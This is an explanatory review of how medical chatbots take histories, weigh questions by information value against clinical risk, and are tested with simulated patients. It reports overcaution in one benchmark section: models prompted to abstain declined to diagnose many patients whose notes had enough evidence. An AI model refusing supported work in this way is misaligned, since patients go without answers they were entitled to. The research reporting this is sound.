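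OpenAI does not say in these announcements that it used rubric scores as the reward in training, or that it chose a version because of its HealthBench score, though both are plausible inferences. HealthBench cannot have caused the earlier fall in disclaimers, because Sharma and colleagues had tested GPT-4.5 and found no disclaimers before HealthBench was released. Earlier physician feedback could have contributed, but OpenAI dates that work to the two years before January 2026, when disclaimers were already uncommon.

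The scores show large improvements on what the physicians asked for. OpenAI published overall HealthBench results for GPT-5 and earlier models. It also reported how often these models made errors in high-stakes situations, using criteria that several physicians had agreed on.

| Model | HealthBench score | Errors in high-stakes situations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 20.6% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 18.5% |
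| o3 | 59.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5, main version | 54.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 67.2% | 0.4% |

Longer reasoning before answering doesn't explain all of this improvement. The main version of GPT-5 answers quickly, while o1 reasons at length, yet o1 made about ten times as many high-stakes errors. Something else in how OpenAI built the models must have changed. Either training on medical rubrics or better general training could explain the difference. OpenAI designed the test and supplied the grader, so the results show progress towards the company's own definition of a good answer.

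### Is less deferral better for users?

A refusal does the most harm when someone has no doctor to ask or needs an ambulance. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its January announcement, which describes people "left to navigate a complex healthcare system on their own". The argument for answering gets stronger as the answers improve. For its June announcement, OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies in all. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physicians' and found that they less often missed red flags or failed to ask for needed context. This was OpenAI's own comparison, and it covered only written replies, while a doctor's advantage may lie partly in examining the patient and following up.

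Even if OpenAI is right about refusals, that doesn't justify removing disclaimers, because a model can answer a question fully and still add one sentence about what it is. The argument against disclaimers is that people stop noticing a warning they see every time. Identical wording also can't help anyone tell a dangerous symptom from a harmless one. These are good objections to stock wording, but they apply less to Sharma and colleagues' proposal to adapt each disclaimer to the seriousness of the case.

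The main argument for keeping disclaimers is that people trust chatbots too much. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at MIT, says his research found that people generally overtrust AI models on health questions. He argues that removing disclaimers increases usage by making people worry less about false medical advice. He also objects to making users responsible for judging the answers, because this relieves companies of the obligation to give correct advice.

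OpenAI has a commercial interest in health. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) described the January launch as an attempt to become a hub for personal health data. By July, OpenAI was telling customers that its strongest model for health, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to paid users. It also reported that more than 300 million people a week were asking health questions, up from 230 million in January. This doesn't prove that OpenAI removed disclaimers to attract users, because a wish to be more helpful would lead to many of the same changes, and people are likely to return to a chatbot they find helpful.

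The dispute over disclaimers depends largely on whether they change what people do. The two experiments that Reis and colleagues cite had conflicting results. In one, disclaimers had little effect, while in the other they increased contact with health professionals. Pataranutaporn's finding about overtrust doesn't settle this question either, because people may trust a chatbot too much with or without a warning.

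Even an increase in calls to doctors would be hard to interpret, because the callers could be people with dangerous symptoms or people who would have recovered at home. A more informative trial would give everyone the same medical advice and vary only the ending: no warning, a stock disclaimer, or a referral that names the symptoms to watch for. Researchers would then count how many people with urgent problems stayed at home and how many with minor problems went to hospital.

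## How does a model take a history and reach a diagnosis?

A rubric can reward a chatbot for asking about a red flag, but taking a history requires a series of questions, and the best next question depends on the answers so far. An ordinary chatbot simply writes its next reply, without a separate procedure for choosing the question. Nothing outside the conversation tracks what is still unknown or determines when to stop asking.

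Training hasn't always helped with this. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, notes that much of the early work on improving and testing language models used isolated prompts. According to *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models such as Alibaba's Qwen series also learned from single exchanges. Training on single exchanges teaches a model to answer as well as it can from what the user has already said, whereas a clinician assumes the patient has left something out.

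### A system built for interviewing

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) surrounds a language model with a program that runs the interview. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that 100 patients used before appointments at a Boston clinic. It ran on general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training, so it differed from an ordinary chatbot in the instructions and control logic around the model.

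AMIE keeps a record with four parts: a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft management plan. It updates the record during the conversation and uses it to write the next question. If a patient says "I've had a bad headache since this morning", the record might start with tension-type headache and migraine as the leading diagnoses and list the speed of onset as missing information.

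The interview has five phases. The examples in the table are invented.

| Phase | What AMIE does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Builds rapport and collects basic details and the main complaint | "What would you like help with today?" |
| History taking | Asks about symptoms and background, guided by its current diagnoses and the gaps in its record | "Did the pain come on suddenly or build up?" |
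| Diagnostic validation | Tests and revises its diagnoses, then summarises the history for the patient to correct | "You've had throbbing pain and nausea since 7 a.m. Is that right?" |
| Assessment | Presents possible diagnoses and next steps, tentatively and with a disclaimer | "This could be a migraine. You may want to ask your doctor about treatment." |
| Wrap-up | Answers questions and sometimes updates the assessment | "Is there anything you'd like me to explain?" |

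The validation phase guards against premature diagnosis, because AMIE has to test possible diagnoses before sharing them. No phase is specifically for detecting red flags, though, and the clinic's staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care.

The design builds on an earlier version of AMIE, which *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. After the first few exchanges, the system drafts a differential, or list of possible diagnoses, without showing it to the patient. It then prompts the language model, as a separate task, to judge whether there is enough information for a reasonable differential. If there isn't, the system asks the patient a question to fill a gap in the record or help decide between diagnoses, adds the answer to the record and repeats the check.

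Saab and colleagues measured what this structure adds by comparing the full system with the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, given only instructions, in simulated consultations. The full system's first diagnosis was right in 98% of cases involving clinical documents, compared with 89% for the model alone. The figures were 84% and 75% for one set of skin photographs, and 28% and 20% for heart tracings. The structure helped, but a general-purpose model with good instructions already achieved most of the full system's accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash also marked the results, so the comparison would be stronger with human judges.

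Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE grew more confident and narrowed its list of possible diagnoses as the clinic interviews went on, whether or not its first diagnosis turned out to be right. Further questions improved accuracy only in the conversations that ended with the right diagnosis. A system that used its confidence to decide when to stop asking questions would therefore have had little warning of its mistakes.

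### Calculating what a question is worth

AMIE leaves the choice of question to the language model's judgement. MedClarify, which Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, introduced in February, uses a calculation instead. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model lists five possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. The model writes several candidate questions. Most set the leading diagnosis against one of the alternatives, and one looks for diseases that aren't on the list.
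3. For each question, the model imagines a "yes" and a "no" and writes the list of diagnoses that would follow. MedClarify uses these lists to score the question.
4. MedClarify asks the question with the highest score and updates its confidence in each diagnosis.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(disease | answer) = P(answer | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(answer)

The probability of each disease after the patient answers is its probability before the question, multiplied by how often people with that disease would give that answer, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the diseases add up to 100%.

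The score relies mainly on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the list of diagnoses is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each disease, and the sum runs over all the diseases. Entropy is zero when one disease is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, weighting each answer by its probability. *MoBayes* (2026), another design for diagnostic conversations, notes that a yes-or-no question can remove at most one bit when all the diseases are equally likely. Identifying one of eight such diseases therefore takes at least three yes-or-no questions.

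Suppose the headache has a 90% probability of being a tension-type headache, 9% of being a migraine and 1% of being caused by a brain bleed. The system asks whether the pain reached its peak within a minute. This is a good question because, according to the medical review *Other primary headaches*, the speed of onset of a sudden headache helps with diagnosis, while its severity doesn't. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

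| | Tension-type headache | Migraine | Brain bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of answering "yes" | 2% | 5% | 80% |
| After a "yes" | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| After a "no" | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |

In an imagined group of 10,000 people with headaches, 100 have a bleed. Those who answer "yes" are 180 people with tension-type headache, 45 with migraine and 80 with a bleed. So 80 of the 305 people who answer "yes" (26%) have a bleed, compared with 20 of the 9,695 who answer "no".

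The entropy is 0.516 bits before the question, 1.363 after a "yes" and 0.4515 after a "no". About 3% of people answer "yes", so the expected gain is:

0.516 − (0.0305 × 1.363 + 0.9695 × 0.4515) ≈ 0.04 bits

This is a very low score for a question that can reveal a brain bleed. Most people answer "no", which barely changes the list of possible diagnoses. A "yes" makes the diagnosis less certain because a brain bleed becomes a serious possibility, although tension-type headache is still the most likely explanation.

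Suppose the system could also ask whether the pain is throbbing, and that 10% of people with tension-type headache, 80% with migraine and 20% with a bleed would say "yes". This question separates the two common diagnoses well, and its expected information gain is 0.15 bits, about four times that of the previous question. A system that chose by information gain alone would ask it first, even though the probability of a bleed would stay close to 1% whatever the answer.

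### When to send someone to hospital

Whether to send someone to hospital depends on the probability of a bleed and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If p is the probability of a bleed, the expected costs are:

- **Sending the person to hospital:** (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- **Keeping the person at home:** p × cost of a miss

Each cost is the extra harm from making the wrong choice instead of the right one. The two expected costs are equal when p reaches the action threshold:

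p* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Above this threshold, going to hospital is the better choice. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when to treat a patient, and notes that it also applies to referrals.

If a missed bleed is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the threshold for going to hospital is a 1/51, or about 2%, probability of a bleed. Before any questions, the probability is 1%, so the advice is to stay at home. A "yes" to the question about speed raises it to 26% and changes the advice to going to hospital, while a "no" lowers it to 0.2%. Either answer to the question about throbbing leaves the probability below 2%, so that question can't change the advice.

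The difference is large across all 10,000 people. If an unnecessary trip counts as one unit of harm, keeping everyone at home causes 5,000 units, all from the 100 missed bleeds. Sending everyone in causes 9,900. Asking about speed and acting on the answer leads to 225 unnecessary trips and 20 missed bleeds, for a total of 1,225 units. Asking only about throbbing leaves the total at 5,000.

The question most useful for naming the disease can therefore differ from the one most useful for keeping the patient safe. Decision theorists have long distinguished the amount of information from its usefulness for a decision, which *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) traces to work by Howard in 1966. *Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) measured how often the two conflict in medical dialogue by comparing a rule that chose questions to reduce entropy, a measure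 of uncertainty, with one that chose them to reduce the risk from severe disease. Both rules were given the same 2,000 partly complete patient cases and the same candidate questions. In 11.4% of cases, the first rule's question reduced uncertainty more, while the second rule's question reduced severity risk more. That is too many to ignore in a system that millions of people might use.

The figure of 50 is a value judgement, and people will disagree about it. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest reversing the calculation. For a given probability p, they work out how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify acting. This ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is about 3 at 26% and about 480 at 0.2%. The answer about speed therefore determines the advice for anyone whose own ratio lies between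 those numbers, so people don't have to agree on exactly 50.

The probabilities matter too. *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, a Portuguese guide to headache red flags, cites a study of people with a headache that peaked in under a minute but no neurological signs. Of these, 6.2% had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. This is well below the invented 26% but still above a 2% threshold, though not above every threshold that looks reasonable. A test prompt in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) treats a missed emergency as 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which gives a threshold of 9%. A 6.2% risk would then justify staying at home, contrary to the NHS advice to call 999. Counting the other dangerous causes of such headaches would bring the risk closer to 9%, but a developer who chose a ratio of 10 instead of 50 could still change the advice.

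An unclear answer is also weaker evidence. *MoBayes* gives a formula for reducing the effect of an answer when the system isn't sure what the patient meant. In the invented example, if the system is 90% confident that the patient meant "yes", the probability of a bleed rises to 6% instead of 26%. An answer like "Yes, I think so" may therefore need a follow-up question, such as what the patient was doing when the pain began.

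A language model doesn't necessarily make any of these calculations when it gives advice. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a system that really weighs the harm of each mistake should move its threshold in the right direction and by the right amount when those harms change. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tested models on simple choices between acting and holding back, with a different penalty for each mistake, and found that models without special training failed even at these.

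### How well MedClarify works

MedClarify's scoring differs from the textbook method in a way that matters for rare emergencies. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses the textbook method, which weights each possible answer by its probability. MedClarify gives "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each. In the headache example, this would treat the "yes" that increases uncertainty as though it happened half the time instead of 3% of the time. The question about speed would score −0.39 bits and the question about throbbing −0.13, so the throbbing question would still come first, by a wider margin than under the textbook method.

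Information gain makes up only half of the score MedClarify uses to choose questions. Another 35% favours questions whose two answers point to unrelated kinds of disease, and the remaining 15% favours keeping the list of diagnoses broad. These last two terms might still lead MedClarify to ask the question about speed, but neither accounts for how dangerous a disease is.

The stopping rules have the same limitation. MedClarify stops when it has asked ten questions, when its confidence in the leading diagnosis exceeds 97%, or when that diagnosis is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the next. In the headache example, a "no" to the question about throbbing would put tension-type headache at 97% and migraine at 2%. That 95-point lead would end the interview, so the system would never ask how fast the pain came on.

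Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 written cases from three collections, using Meta's Llama 3.3-70B as the language model. In the hardest test, the system began with only the patient's demographic details and main symptom, and could question a simulated patient who had the full case. MedClarify's first diagnosis was right 26.9 percentage points more often than when the same model answered immediately. A simpler version that asked questions without calculating their value scored 5.7 points lower than MedClarify, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all.

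The advantage over the simpler version varied by collection:

| Collection | Simpler questioning | MedClarify |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| MediQ | 41.2% | 46.1% |
| MedQA | 44.3% | 48.4% |

Even with up to ten questions, MedClarify's first diagnosis was wrong in more than half of the cases in each collection. But its confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the simpler version's did, with an average gap of 0.16 compared with 0.37. With GPT-5.1 as the language model, MedClarify's advantage on MediQ was only 2.3 points, which may mean that stronger models need less help choosing questions.

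The simulated patient also gave unusually clear answers and could report laboratory and imaging results, which someone at home with a new symptom usually wouldn't have. When Wong and colleagues hid only the imaging results in the NEJM cases, MedClarify beat the model that answered immediately by 23.7 points. Some of MedClarify's success may therefore come from obtaining test results rather than taking a history.

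A better diagnosis doesn't always lead to better advice. In one example, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. The simpler version diagnoses an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. MedClarify asks whether the pain spreads to his back and whether he has drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnoses acute pancreatitis. Wong and colleagues count this as a success for MedClarify. The correct diagnosis matters for his treatment, but he should go to hospital at once in either case.

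### Deciding, asking or deferring

After each answer, a system can give its conclusion, ask another question or leave the judgement to a clinician. The headache example suggests that it should ask when an answer could change the advice and the expected benefit is greater than the burden of answering. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a method on this principle and tested it on four tasks, including medical diagnosis. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing AI agents, scoring whether they find the few missing facts that would change a decision.

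Tests of medical models have more often let the model choose between answering and abstaining. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain helped, while larger models and more advanced prompts made little difference. But abstaining could mean either that one more question would settle the matter or that the patient needs a doctor, and the model should reply differently in each case.

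In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) took 50 synthetic patient cases covering 49 conditions and presented each with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, making 200 situations. In each one, three models had to diagnose the patient, ask for more information or transfer the case to a clinician, without being told how much evidence was missing. A model that chose to ask could pick one question from a list. It then saw the answer from the patient's record and had to diagnose the patient or transfer the case.

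Given identical evidence, at least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B tended to ask for more information, and still did so in half the cases after it had received everything in the record. That isn't clearly a mistake, since Qwen wasn't told it had the whole record and a real patient could have told it more. GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini.

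Yang and Wu then tested whether Qwen chose useful questions. In 105 situations where it asked, they compared the question it picked with one drawn at random from the same list:

| After one answer | Qwen's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Was correct when it gave a diagnosis | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Asking its own questions seemed to make Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but not more accurate when it gave one. The increase in diagnoses was on the edge of statistical significance, and the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. In the 81 situations where Qwen's question differed from the random one, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. The test used only one random question per situation, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result resembles AMIE's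 record, where more information brought more confidence even when the diagnosis was wrong.

Adding the option to ask didn't make Qwen clearly safer either. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, it gave 78 correct and 30 wrong. The option to ask prevented 14 of the original errors, but the number of wrong diagnoses fell by only two, so Qwen must have made at least 12 new errors in other situations.

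These counts can't show which model behaved best, because the cases specified the correct diagnosis but not whether the model should have decided, asked or deferred. They also don't separate urgent deferrals from routine ones, because Yang and Wu didn't ask the models how soon the patient should be seen.

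## Do models ask the right questions and know when to stop?

Yang and Wu's models could ask only one question, from a ready-made list. Other researchers test whole interviews by hiding most of a patient's record and making the model ask for it.

### How an interactive test works

In a typical test, one language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient, answering from a record the doctor can't see. The doctor starts with little more than the main complaint, such as "I've had a bad headache since this morning." If the record says the pain peaked within a minute, the patient should mention this only if the doctor asks how it began. The interview ends when the doctor commits to a diagnosis or reaches the limit on questions. Researchers can score which facts the doctor obtained, whether it had enough information to commit to a diagnosis, and whether the diagnosis was correct.

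Testing whether a model asks the right questions only works if the simulated patient doesn't volunteer everything. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a system for training medical models, the patient answers only the first of several questions asked at once, keeps replies under about 50 words, and gives background only when the doctor asks for it directly. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), a test of medical questioning, limits each reply to three facts.

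*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, turned written exam cases into interviews. Simply telling leading models to ask questions made their diagnoses less accurate. Having the model estimate its confidence in a separate step before deciding whether to ask or answer improved accuracy by 22.3%, but the models still did worse than when they had the full record from the start.

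In another early test, CRAFT-MD, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2,000 written cases. The models diagnosed less accurately in conversation than from the written case. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found a similar drop with questions from neurosurgery board exams.

Both early tests relied heavily on the final diagnosis, which a model can get right without asking anything useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that one mid-sized model answered roughly 60–70% of MediQ cases correctly from the opening information alone. Newer tests therefore also score the interview.

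### Diagnosing too soon

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) measures when models commit to a diagnosis. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, each divided into up to five sections: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests and other relevant diagnoses. A model gets the first section and can diagnose, ask for more information or abstain. If it asks for more, it gets the next section, regardless of what it asked for. Safe-Psych has no simulated patient, so it tests when a model diagnoses, but not how good its questions are.

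Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which each note supported a diagnosis, or decided that it never did. The table shows how the timing categories would apply to a note that first supported a diagnosis at the third section.

| Timing | What the model does | Likely cost in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Premature | Diagnoses after section 1 or 2 | The diagnosis rests on too little evidence |
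| On time | Diagnoses after section 3 | None |
| Late | Diagnoses after section 4 or 5 | Delay and unnecessary questions or tests |
| Never | Gives no diagnosis | The patient goes without an answer that the evidence supported |

Presacan and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt asked for a diagnosis and didn't mention asking for more information or abstaining, the vast majority of diagnoses were premature. When the first section of a note was not enough for a diagnosis, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. The prompt probably contributed, since a model that followed it literally would diagnose immediately. But people make much the same request when they ask a chatbot what is wrong with them.

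A second prompt told the models to diagnose only when they had enough evidence, and otherwise to ask for more or, at the end, to abstain. Premature diagnoses fell sharply and on-time diagnoses rose, but the models now failed to diagnose many patients whose notes contained enough evidence.

The same trade-off appeared when models were given the whole note at once and allowed to abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, diagnosed over 90%. Mistral 3.1 diagnosed fewer of these patients, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the sufficient notes. Encouraging models to abstain seems to make them less likely to diagnose in general, without making them much better at telling which patients they should diagnose.

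Premature diagnoses were also less accurate than on-time ones. That suggests waiting helps, though the two groups may have contained different patients. The figures for insufficient notes are rough because only 9% of the notes were insufficient. The psychiatrists agreed with each other on whether a note was sufficient 90% of the time and, when both thought it was, on the exact diagnosis 80% of the time.

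### Finding the missing facts

Asking for more information is only useful if the model asks for the right information. Huang and colleagues built problems in which they knew exactly which facts were missing, then checked whether a model had obtained enough of them to leave only one possible answer, which they call final sufficiency. Each problem came in several versions with the same opening information but different hidden answers, so a model couldn't do well by guessing the most common answer.

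The medical problems came from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. In one, a patient has pelvic pain, and whether the pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Huang and colleagues hid the last few findings on the path to the answer, and in some tests added ten distractors, irrelevant topics the model could waste questions on. Models that asked in the right order gave more accurate answers, even among those that obtained every necessary fact. The order mattered most when more facts were missing and there were more distractors. Models still made some errors when they were given the decision trees.

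Logic puzzles allowed more precise measurements. Models almost always recognised that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the exact pair of missing facts in more than 40% of puzzles. A poor first question did little harm if the second was good. On the puzzles with the most missing facts, the models that kept asking useful questions did better.

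Huang and colleagues also varied how many questions models could ask in the logic puzzles and in a set of genetics problems. With the same total number of questions, models often learned more of what they needed when they spread the questions over several turns than when they asked several at once. If this carries over to medicine, a chatbot would do better to ask one question at a time than to end its answer with a list of questions, as ChatGPT did with the dizzy user.

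*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on simulated patients built from the hospital records of 437 real people. The models could ask one question per turn, for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for its questioning technique and almost never repeated itself, but it left out past medical history in 93% of consultations. Every model left it out in at least 62%. Models also failed to follow up unclear answers in about 90–99% of consultations.

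These failures probably lowered diagnostic accuracy, but they don't account for all the errors. In the 190 consultations where every model had gathered enough information, diagnostic scores on a five-point scale were only 0.15 to 0.28 points higher than in the full set.

The test may exaggerate some of the omissions. The records came from intensive-care patients, while the instructions described an outpatient consultation. Someone in intensive care may have a medical history too long to cover in 15 questions. GPT-5 also marked all the consultations, including its own, although five medical experts reviewed a sample of 120 and broadly agreed with its marking.

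### Asking for too long

A model that never stops asking isn't safe either, because questions take time and effort and some patients need urgent help. In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran interviews of five to nine turns with 520 invented patients. Longer interviews produced more of the facts listed in diagnostic guidelines, but not more accurate diagnoses. Seo and colleagues suggest that a model can keep asking about a loosely related symptom. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini, which made the diagnosis from each interview, couldn't use the extra facts well.

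In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared how long current models keep asking questions. They created 345 simulated patients covering 23 psychiatric disorders and allowed up to 20 turns per conversation. After each answer, the model listed the disorders it still considered possible, and the researchers compared this list with the disorders that the evidence had not ruled out. They also measured how much of the required evidence the model had collected for its final diagnosis, whether or not that diagnosis was correct.

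| Model | Average turns | Required evidence collected | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 73% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.4 | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 63% | 41% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.5 | 58% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 asked nearly twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 5 and collected slightly more evidence, but it was no more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B had the longest interviews and the worst results, largely because its questions were poorly targeted. Most models tended to drop disorders from their lists before the evidence had ruled them out.

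A diagnosis can have enough evidence behind it and still be wrong. In 30% of its interviews, Llama reached a wrong diagnosis that met the researchers' standard for supporting evidence. Many psychiatric disorders share symptoms, so a model can gather plenty of support for one while overlooking another.

Neither DIPSY nor Safe-Psych gives credit for stopping because someone needs urgent help. If a model ended an interview to send someone to hospital, both tests could count the interview as having gathered too little evidence. Shin and colleagues also left safety assessment out of their scoring, so a model would lose no points specifically for failing to ask a depressed patient about suicide. Because every DIPSY patient fully meets the criteria for a disorder, the test can't show whether a model would diagnose a healthy person with one.

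### When a turn limit forces a diagnosis

Turn limits keep tests affordable but can make errors hard to interpret. Niu and colleagues required a diagnosis and a treatment plan at the fifteenth turn, even if the model still lacked information. A wrong answer could mean that the model had asked poor questions, or that it would have continued or referred the patient if there had been no limit. Llama averaged 19.4 turns out of a possible 20 in DIPSY, so many of its diagnoses were probably forced too.

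The turn limit doesn't explain every failure to gather enough information. Huang and colleagues usually limited interviews to ten turns and found that the limit made little difference to final sufficiency, because models often stopped too early by themselves. Safe-Psych handles the problem better by letting a model abstain when the note runs out. An interview test could similarly let the model end with a referral, and score separately whether the referral was appropriate.

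### Are simulated patients like real ones?

Researchers often check simulated patients by asking experts whether they seem realistic. Three clinical psychologists gave DIPSY's conversations an average of 4.65 out of 5 for realism. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), people did worse than chance at identifying replies from patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated replies were still measurably more formal, more consistent in vocabulary and less varied in emotion than human replies.

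A reply can therefore sound realistic even if the simulated patients are not realistic as a group. Experts may also disagree about what is realistic. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians preferred a deliberately vaguer patient in 46% of comparisons and the original in 24%, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

*The Average Patient* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison. The researchers had 17 models answer symptom questionnaires as patients and compared them with real people who had the same total scores. People with the same total can have quite different problems. On the PHQ-9, which rates how often someone has had each of nine symptoms of depression, one person may sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. Across the questionnaires, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times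 less than the real people. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

The same thing happened in interviews. When the researchers told a model playing a patient only how severe the depression was, the simulated patient had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5% of interviews. Among real people with the same total scores, the figure was 49–85%. An interviewer that assumed every symptom was present would therefore have looked as good as one that asked carefully. When the simulated patients were given the symptoms of real survey respondents, the careful interviewer identified 96–98% of symptoms correctly, compared with 81% for one that assumed every symptom was present.

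Using real symptom profiles restored half to two-thirds of the natural variation. AIPatient Arena is partly protected from this problem because its patients come from individual records. DIPSY's patients also have detailed profiles, but these come from diagnostic criteria, so they may be neater than real cases.

More detailed profiles can make simulated patients easier to diagnose. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed two simulated versions of each of 30 cases, one basic and one built from a more detailed profile. They flagged errors in 16 interviews with the basic version and four with the detailed one. Their first diagnosis was the intended one in 24 interviews with the basic version and 29 with the detailed one. The latter result is good evidence that the simulator follows its profile, but real psychiatric patients are unlikely to be that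 easy to diagnose.

Simulated patients may also be too cooperative. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations outside medicine, found that simulated users were easier to satisfy than real ones and gave much more positive feedback. Tests that use simulated patients may therefore overestimate how well a chatbot copes with real ones.

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, interview simulated patients designed to be difficult. The test covered 85 conditions, each of which at least one of the models had diagnosed correctly when the patient cooperated. The table shows some of the difficult behaviours tested.

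| Patient's behaviour | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 79% |
| Vague | 80% |
| Incoherent | 81% |
| Impatient | 72% |
| Withholds facts | 69% |
| Invents symptoms | 56% |

Invented symptoms did the most damage, and asking more questions didn't make up for them. But these symptoms were designed to mislead. In one example, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo also reports slurred speech, which suggests a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain. A human doctor would probably be misled too, and sending this patient to hospital would be sensible. The results for patients who withhold information may be more relevant to everyday use, since Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60–81% of patients said they had kept relevant information from a clinician.

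Unclear answers could still be harmful. The incoherent patients in Luo and colleagues' study talked at length and revealed slightly more facts than cooperative ones, but a real person who is confused or in pain might say less, or misremember when the symptoms began. Niu and colleagues found that models seldom follow up unclear answers, which would matter much more with such a patient.

The number of questions a doctor model asks also depends partly on which model simulates the patient. Shin and colleagues ran DIPSY twice, first with GPT-5.6 Terra as both patient and judge, then with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles. GPT-5.4's average interview fell from 15.1 turns to 10.6, but Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model both times.

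Strict rules about what a simulated patient may reveal make scoring fairer, but they also reward interviews that resemble a questionnaire. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a clinician's remark that a simulated patient couldn't fight their way out of the numbness drew a fuller answer than the question before it. DIPSY's patient reveals a fact only when the doctor's question targets it, so the same remark would probably have drawn nothing.

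None of these studies had the same model interview both real patients and simulations of those patients. Such a comparison would show directly whether a model that asks good questions in a test also does so in practice, and whether real people give it the answers it needs.

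## Does being questioned by a model help real users?

Simulated patients can't show whether an interview helps the person answering the questions. Four studies have looked at real users, but they measured different outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is whether the chatbot's list of diagnoses contains the right one. Satisfaction is how people rate the conversation, and intended action is what they say they will do next. Health is whether they end up better or worse off. Someone can get the right diagnosis and rate the conversation highly, but still stay at home during an emergency.

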